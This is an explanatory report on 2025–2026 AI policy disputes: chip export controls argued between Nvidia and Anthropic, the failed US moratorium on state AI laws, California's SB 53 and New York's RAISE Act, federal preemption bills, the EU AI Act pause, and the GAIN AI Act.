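Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it appeared. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chip-making equipment, had complained to President Biden in a letter, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). The Association's president, John Neuffer, said the rule would give up important markets to competitors.

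Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and praised the first Trump administration. He complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. This objection was weak because a shop in Warsaw could have imported many gaming cards before reaching the equivalent of 1,700 H100s.

Oracle objected to more than the caps. Its *America Last* (2025) called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable", but added that American industry did not oppose stronger controls on AI chips. The rule also limited the share of compute a provider could keep abroad, which hurts a provider most when much of its growth is abroad. Oracle was smaller than Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing and was expanding abroad. Three months earlier it had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia,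 a capped country.

Microsoft said in January that it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the export limits, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). It had lobbied against them, though a large provider might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors struggle to meet. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later pressed the Trump administration to loosen the limits on capped countries.

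### Nvidia's argument for selling abroad

Much of Nvidia's argument is about software. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to rework it before it runs on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Nvidia argues that if developers everywhere learn on American chips, American companies will keep setting the standard. This is convincing for countries like Poland or Malaysia, which have no AI chip industry to protect, but less so for China, whose government wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Sales there might slow the switch to Chinese chips without preventing it.

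Nvidia also argues that export bans help its competitors, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, which gains more money and more customers to help it find faults in its chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. But the argument about Huawei depends on it being able to supply the customers Nvidia loses. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, extra orders lengthen its waiting list and perhaps raise its prices, but don't immediately increase its output.

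The last part of the argument is that foreign revenue pays for domestic research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and still made a net profit of $72.9 billion. It could have lost every Chinese customer without cutting its research budget. AMD spent $6.5 billion on research in 2024 and made a profit of only $1.6 billion, so it could have absorbed a much smaller loss before cutting research. A smaller market reduces the return on research even for Nvidia, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the company couldn't fund it.

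Some critics of the controls were outside the chip industry. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security. The think tank wanted the government to work more closely with allies and speed up licensing.

### Anthropic's argument for controls

Anthropic starts from the claim that compute largely decides who leads in AI. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If researchers double the efficiency of training, a model that solves 40% costs $5 million. But companies spend the savings on a bigger training run because a more capable model is so valuable. Better methods therefore do not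 reduce their demand for chips.

Anthropic also argued that China cannot make enough good chips itself. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) compared Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200. The 910C performed 1.04 trillion operations a second per watt, half the GB200's 2.08 trillion. Only about a fifth of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came off the production line without defects, and export controls stopped Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

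Anthropic conceded that Huawei could match Nvidia's complete systems, which Huawei did by joining more chips together. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate inefficient chips, so the number of chips Huawei could make mattered more than the power each one used. Huawei's poor production yield is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's case than the comparison of performance per watt.

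Anthropic also treats smuggling as a sign that the controls restrict supply, since people would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips they could buy as easily at home. Smuggling also shows that some chips get past the controls, but Amodei argues that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade and would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips.

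The argument depends heavily on how soon those systems arrive. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. If he was right, a ban that worked for two or three years could be worth having even if it made Huawei stronger in the 2030s. If AI becomes important more gradually, China has time to build the industry that Nvidia warned about. Amodei also thought a short lead might become a lasting one because AI could help build better AI.

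### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a week after the Diffusion Rule appeared. V3 came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said training it cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% in a day.

Opponents of the rule took this as evidence for their side. Oracle argued that the rule assumed America was far enough ahead for supply limits to hold China back, and that DeepSeek had put that lead in doubt. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with export controls, which would mean that a Chinese company had nearly caught up using chips it was allowed to buy.

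Amodei replied that V3's low cost was unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the previous year's American models, which he counted as another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much to train. The $6 million left out research and the chips DeepSeek used for other work. According to press reports, the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

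According to the same reports, those chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Only the H100s would have had to be smuggled, because the H800 was legal to export until October 2023 and the H20 was still legal. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without American chips.

DeepSeek's V3 model is weak evidence that the chip export controls had worked. In January Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. In April Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo the main constraint and estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute for the same result. Both claims could be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for its next models. In that case, the next models would test the controls better than V3 did.

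Anthropic had broader evidence from the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates the gap widens by a factor of about 1.7 each year and 4.6 over three years. But the Chinese slowdown began before the American government introduced its general chip controls in October 2022, so something else must have started it, though the controls may have later prolonged it.

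### What developers asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and by mid-March it had received more than 10,000 relevant responses, according to NITRD (2025), the federal office that published them. Anthropic (2025) wanted tighter export controls, while Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted to sell to more countries. Google sided with cloud providers in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta wrote mostly about open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

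| Developer | Request on chips | Request on models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Control the H20, lower the 1,700-chip threshold, and require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries hosting more than 50,000 American chips | Control exports of certain model weights |
| OpenAI | Keep three groups of countries but admit many more to the top one, and coordinate international bans on Huawei chips | Balance any controls on weights against the spread of American models |
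| Google | "Balanced" controls, faster licensing, and less burden on American cloud providers | Work with allies on security standards |
| Meta | Chips were not its main concern | No export controls on open models |

OpenAI wanted the middle group to include only countries with a history of letting controlled technology reach China. It used the sales term "Total Addressable Market" for the world outside China and its few allies. The proposal suited OpenAI, which had customers almost everywhere and planned to build data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates was a capped country, and in May OpenAI announced a very large data centre there, in Abu Dhabi, with Nvidia and Oracle among its partners.

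Google supported the rule's security aims and, like Anthropic, wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security. Meta defended an exemption that open models already had. Platformer noted that Meta and OpenAI both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. Anthropic had also favoured export controls before DeepSeek released R1.

A company's products do not fully predict its position on exports. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to closed models and competed with DeepSeek, yet they disagreed about how many countries should be able to buy chips without restrictions.

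### Why a weak chip mattered

The H20's fast memory made up for its slow processor when it ran models. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each. An H20 can read 4 trillion bytes a second, so each token takes at least

70 billion ÷ 4 trillion = 0.0175 seconds

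An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second and needs 0.021 seconds to read the model's parameters. The H20 has a much weaker processor, but the arithmetic takes it only about 0.0005 seconds, so for a single user it is still about a fifth faster than the H100. In training, the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

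The H20 loses its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. In this example, the H100 overtakes it at about 45 users. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs, a factor that favors the H20.

In its March submission, Anthropic argued that the distinction between training and running models was also breaking down. Developers had begun to train reasoning models such as R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which the H20 does well.

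Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s, worth $12 billion, to China in 2024, and Chinese companies then ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion, according to press reports cited in Anthropic's April comment. None of these chips required a licence. The new orders equalled more than 1.5 million H100s by memory speed and about 195,000 by processing score, the latter nearly four times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a country like Poland.

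In April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, but the new rule stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth. The chip's slow processor made it hard to sell elsewhere. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of. Anthropic had asked for this restriction a month earlier and welcomed the decision, though there is no public evidence that its request caused it.

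### The quarrel about smuggling

On 30 April Anthropic summarised its comment on the Diffusion Rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). The post mentioned smugglers who hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them "alongside live lobsters". The next day an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*.

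Anthropic had press reports to support both smuggling stories, but the woman with the false bump had been carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers. The lobster shipment did include Nvidia graphics processors. Nvidia had a point that a rack of AI servers is too large to hide under clothing, but it had picked the two oddest examples from Anthropic's comment, which also described much larger cases.

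One of those larger cases was also weak evidence. Anthropic wrote that a South Korean company had helped send 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. That is about $226 a chip, when an H100 cost more than $20,000, so few of them can have been top AI processors. In a more serious case, Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek.

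Even if buyers had spent the whole $390 million on H100s, they would have got about 16,500 at the price Anthropic used. The H20s that China legally bought in 2024 had the same total processing score as about 150,000 H100s. The documented smuggling was small beside the legal trade, although successful smuggling leaves few records. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, shared Anthropic's concern, writing that smuggling was eroding the American lead and asking for better enforcement.

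Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. Anthropic did stand to gain from controls, which would hold back Chinese developers, whose models were cheaper than its own. In its April comment, Anthropic complained that American developers were short of chips and said it hoped that caps abroad would bring data centres to the United States. It also relied heavily on Amazon and Google for compute, and both design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

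A wish to please its backers doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic spoke out, because Google, one of its largest investors, had told the White House that the Diffusion Rule burdened American cloud providers. Nvidia's interest was at least as direct as Anthropic's, since it had just lost billions of dollars in H20 sales.

### Withdrawal, reversal and a share of the revenue

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, a milder step than the bans OpenAI had asked for.

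Nvidia and Oracle got what they wanted, but other factors also contributed. The new administration was already inclined to undo Biden's policies, countries subject to the caps had complained too, and President Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce AI deals. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, later asked that the replacement rule encourage companies to keep most of the compute used to train frontier models in the United States. Months later, Nvidia still called the old rule "doomer science fiction" in a statement quoted in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*.

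In mid-July, after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which was also Nvidia's argument. Lawmakers and former officials asked the Commerce Department to reconsider, and Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and inconsistent with the new AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). The plan promoted exports of American AI but also called for stronger enforcement of chip controls. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised much of the plan and said strict export controls remained crucial.

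In August the administration agreed to license sales by Nvidia and AMD in return for 15% of the revenue. Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025) describes the arrangement without naming the companies. The government's share of 2024's $12 billion in H20 sales would have been $1.8 billion. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also fit neither side's argument, since a payment does not make a dangerous chip safe and a harmless chip should not need a licence. The deal gave the government a financial reason to approve more sales, and in December Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200.

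The reversal brought Nvidia little money at first. The company reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in late July, and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained a backdoor, which it denied. They were also discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

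## 2025: the drive to halt or delay AI laws in the United States and Europe

While Nvidia and Anthropic were arguing over chip exports in the spring of 2025, other large developers were trying to stop American states from regulating AI. Congress can override state laws with a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, and the federal law usually sets a national rule in their place. The measure that the House of Representatives passed that May would instead have imposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, without creating any federal rule to replace them.

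### What the companies had asked for

Many companies had raised the subject in March, in their comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that developers who worked with the federal AI Safety Institute be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*. Taking part would be voluntary, so developers would have traded binding state laws for a federal arrangement they could decline. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws", Fortune (2025) reported.

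Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared the submissions. Meta wanted state laws overridden if they conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Google asked for one national framework for frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz asked for a federal law against state restrictions on model development. Amazon complained about the growing number of different state rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

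The trade association TechNet (2025) made the proposal closest to what the House later passed. It suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the country had national standards. Anthropic was a member of TechNet, but Anthropic's chief executive opposed the House's moratorium three months after TechNet made its proposal.

### How the moratorium changed

In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill, as Bloomberg Government's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025) reported. The ban covered state and local laws regulating AI models, systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It was much broader than TechNet's proposal, which applied only to frontier models and would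 have ended once there were national standards.

Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main supporters, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". On 22 May, the House passed the bill containing the moratorium by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later admitted she had not known about the moratorium and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it.

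Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Every provision in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million of new federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. She then reopened her decision, and the Republicans clarified that a state would risk its older broadband money only if it took some of the new money.

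The older fund was worth $42.5 billion. If the new money were divided among the states in the same proportions, a state would be risking $85 from the older fund for every new dollar it accepted. Poor and rural states would have found the money hardest to refuse. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the older fund, but the amount equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Many of the states under the most pressure to accept were therefore Republican states that had passed few AI laws.

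On 25 June Cruz added a clause allowing "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection. A few days later he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so courts might still have struck down the ones Blackburn wanted to keep.

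### Who lobbied, and who objected

Most companies let trade associations speak for them. INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, lobbied the Senate for the full ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported the ban. American Edge, a group that Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign. Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, campaigned for the ban on social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

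A technology lobbyist who opposed the ban told Obsolete that it had come from Andreessen Horowitz and was a "fluke". The lobbyist said the larger companies wanted the same thing but feared that asking for it would look greedy. This is one anonymous opponent's account, but it fits the companies' March comments, none of which asked for a ban on all state AI laws with nothing to replace them.

Microsoft had changed its position the most. In 2023 its president had asked the Senate to require licences for advanced models, but by 2025 its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, was warning of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". A consultant to the ban's opponents called Microsoft's lobbying "pretty tame", while Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as a top priority for the company. Both accounts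 could be right, since Microsoft could leave the lobbying to INCOMPAS.

The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. They included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, more than 140 civil society groups, the campaigning arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of right-wing Republicans. The attorneys general feared losing laws against deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting software and automated scam calls. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also lobbied against the moratorium.

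Dario Amodei was the only head of a leading developer to oppose the moratorium publicly. In the New York Times in June, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that without a federal plan, it would leave the public with no protection from either the states or Congress. He wanted a federal law requiring leading developers to publish how they test their models and manage their risks. Anthropic already did this, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, so such a law would have placed little extra burden on any of them. The moratorium would also have spared Anthropic from the state laws.

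Amodei sympathized with the wish for one set of rules. He disagreed with other developers mainly about whether Congress should write national rules before it cancelled the state ones.

### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz on 30 June, during an all-night session of amendment votes. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early the next morning, with only the Republican Thom Tillis voting no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

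That result exaggerates the opposition. Since Tillis cast the only vote against removing the ban, Cruz must have voted to remove his own measure. The Democrats were united against the tax bill, so Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators, and at least four had expressed doubts about the ban. Once the ban was going to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The result is better read as a sign that a few Republicans could block the ban and that its supporters cared more about the tax bill.

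### Did state laws really conflict?

One of the two main arguments for preemption was that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules. Sam Altman, who in 2023 had asked Congress to regulate AI, said that a patchwork of state laws would "probably be a real mess". When Obsolete's author asked for two laws that required opposite things, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank supporting the ban, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation but did not name two laws that conflicted. Colorado required employers to keep hiring data that Californians could ask them to delete, but California's law made an exception for data that a company was legally required to keep.

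State laws can be expensive for companies even when they don't contradict each other, because lawyers have to read all of them. But a company can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, so 50 laws do not cost 50 times as much as one. The burden is heavier for a small company selling a hiring tool in many states than for a developer with a large legal department. This makes the argument against a patchwork of state laws stronger for laws on the uses of AI than for laws that apply only to the largest developers.

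The second argument was that regulation would let China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replied that technical leads do not last long enough to justify giving up safeguards, citing figures that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of the moratorium could argue that such a small lead makes every delay more harmful, but the safety laws that states actually passed seem unlikely to cause significant delays. China also regulated its own developers more strictly than the United States did.

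### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, followed it with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Any developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before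 selling it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 does not forbid developers to release a dangerous model or require them to be able to shut one down. It also does not require cloud providers to check their customers. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

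Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, repeating that it preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. The law resembled what Anthropic had asked for in 2024 and included the 15-day deadline it had suggested for reporting an incident. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law lets California accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports, which OpenAI welcomed as a path to "harmonization".

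Meta called the law a positive step, although it had just set up a super PAC for California elections. CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill, so Anthropic was again paying dues to an association lobbying against its position.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while the U.S. Senate was still debating the moratorium. The original version, which was closer to SB 1047, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

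Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that summer that the bill was too broad and might harm smaller companies. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, called it unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result but still wanted a federal law.

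| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
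| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $140 million on training compute could have faced a fine of $14 million for a first violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. A fine that small won't deter a large developer. Having to publish a plan may deter it more, because customers, journalists and people suing the developer can use any breach of that plan against it.

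New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The act is so similar to California's SB 53 that a developer can write one safety plan for both, which weakens the argument that states were bound to produce a patchwork of conflicting rules.

### Nvidia joins the campaign

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn through the annual defence act. On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the act "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Jensen Huang was in Washington that week to lobby on chip exports, and he also criticised state AI laws while there. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* quoted his warning that state-by-state regulation "would drag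 this industry into a halt" and create a national security concern.

Chip makers had stayed out of the debate over SB 1047, and the new state laws gave Nvidia no more duties as a seller of processors than that bill would have. But Nvidia gains from anything that makes AI easier to build and sell, and it risked little by opposing state laws because most of its large customers opposed them too. His claim was exaggerated, at least for SB 53, because having to publish a safety plan and a report for each new model would not stop a company that spends billions of dollars on compute.

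On preemption, then, the chip maker sided with most developers against Anthropic:

| Company | State-law moratorium or preemption, 2025 | Chip export limits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | For preemption | Against the main limits |
| OpenAI | For preemption | Keep them, but let many more countries buy freely |
| Google | For preemption | "Balanced" controls, less burden on cloud providers |
| Meta | For preemption | Not a main concern, except for open models |
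| Microsoft | Supported the moratorium | Looser limits for capped countries |
| Anthropic | Against a moratorium without federal rules | Stricter |

On state laws, OpenAI, Google and Meta were much closer to Nvidia's position than to Anthropic's. People often describe the whole contest as chip makers against model developers, perhaps because Nvidia and Anthropic were on opposite sides of both questions.

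### The December executive order

On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money, which revived a threat the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove. Trump also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override most state AI laws but exempt some, such as those on child safety.

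A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so states could keep enforcing their laws until a court stopped them. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote in March that preemption would take an act of Congress, and the National Law Review suggested that the admission could be awkward for the order's defenders. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant might still discourage a state from passing new laws, but Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

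### Preemption bills in 2026

In 2026 supporters of preemption began offering federal requirements for AI developers in return. On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but apparently not laws on particular uses such as deepfakes.

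The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and tougher on developers than either state law. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the trade association ITI had been lobbying for voluntary standards and limits on developers' liability. The draft's mandatory audits were therefore a real concession. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

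On 23 July Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. One of the bill's aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the sponsors' summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

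By September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a stronger version. Their draft would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from a Reuters report, and the senators had not published a text. They still disagreed about who should test the models. A power to block releases would be much closer to the licences that Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had requested in 2023 than to the voluntary arrangement OpenAI wanted in 2025.

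Congress was running out of time before the November elections. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy thought a broad AI bill was impossible before the vote and unlikely in the weeks after it. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose chamber had passed a moratorium on AI laws a year earlier, wanted developers to regulate themselves and told NPR that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

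By the end of September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress, but the states kept legislating. That month Newsom signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, along with more than a dozen other AI bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Europe's two-year pause

On 3 July 2025, two days after the Senate vote, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act, which was already law. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the heads of ASML, Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. They wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, due that August, and those on high-risk uses, due a year later. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other European laws.

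The complaint had some basis. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems, and the Commission was two months late with its code of practice for general-purpose models. But a fixed two-year delay would also have helped companies that understood the rules and disliked them.

Like most of the signatories, ASML was interested in AI mainly as a user, and it does not sell general-purpose models. In September it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. This gave ASML a direct stake in how Europe regulates developers, but the investment came after the letter, so it doesn't explain why ASML signed.

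The Commission refused at first. A spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, and on 10 July the Commission published the code of practice. The code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, though Google warned that the act and the code might slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It still had to obey the act and would have to prove its compliance some other way. Mistral had asked for a pause a week before it accepted the code. A company can want a law postponed and still prefer clear instructions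 if it isn't.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules after all, and in 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices moved by a year, to August 2028. Companies whose systems were already on the market also got a few extra months to start marking AI-generated content.

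Most of the relief therefore went to companies that use AI or build it into products, as most of the letter's signatories do. Mistral's customers got more time, but Mistral and its American competitors had to meet their duties as developers of general-purpose AI on the original schedule.

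## Autumn 2025: chip buyers against chip sellers over the GAIN AI Act

In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed giving American buyers access to AI chips before Chinese ones. The Trump administration had agreed a few weeks earlier to license sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The senators' Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, set Nvidia against two of its largest customers, Microsoft and Amazon. In February, all three companies were asking the White House to loosen its limits on chip exports, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

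### What a seller would have had to certify

Banks and Warren first offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence act. On 6 November they and four other senators introduced a revised version as a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It covered data-centre chips that reached any one of several thresholds. The thresholds for processing power were the ones the Commerce Department had adopted in October 2023, but the senators added others for how fast a chip could move data. The bill covered any chip that could read 1,400 gigabytes a second from its memory, however slow its processor, including the H20, which could read 4,000.

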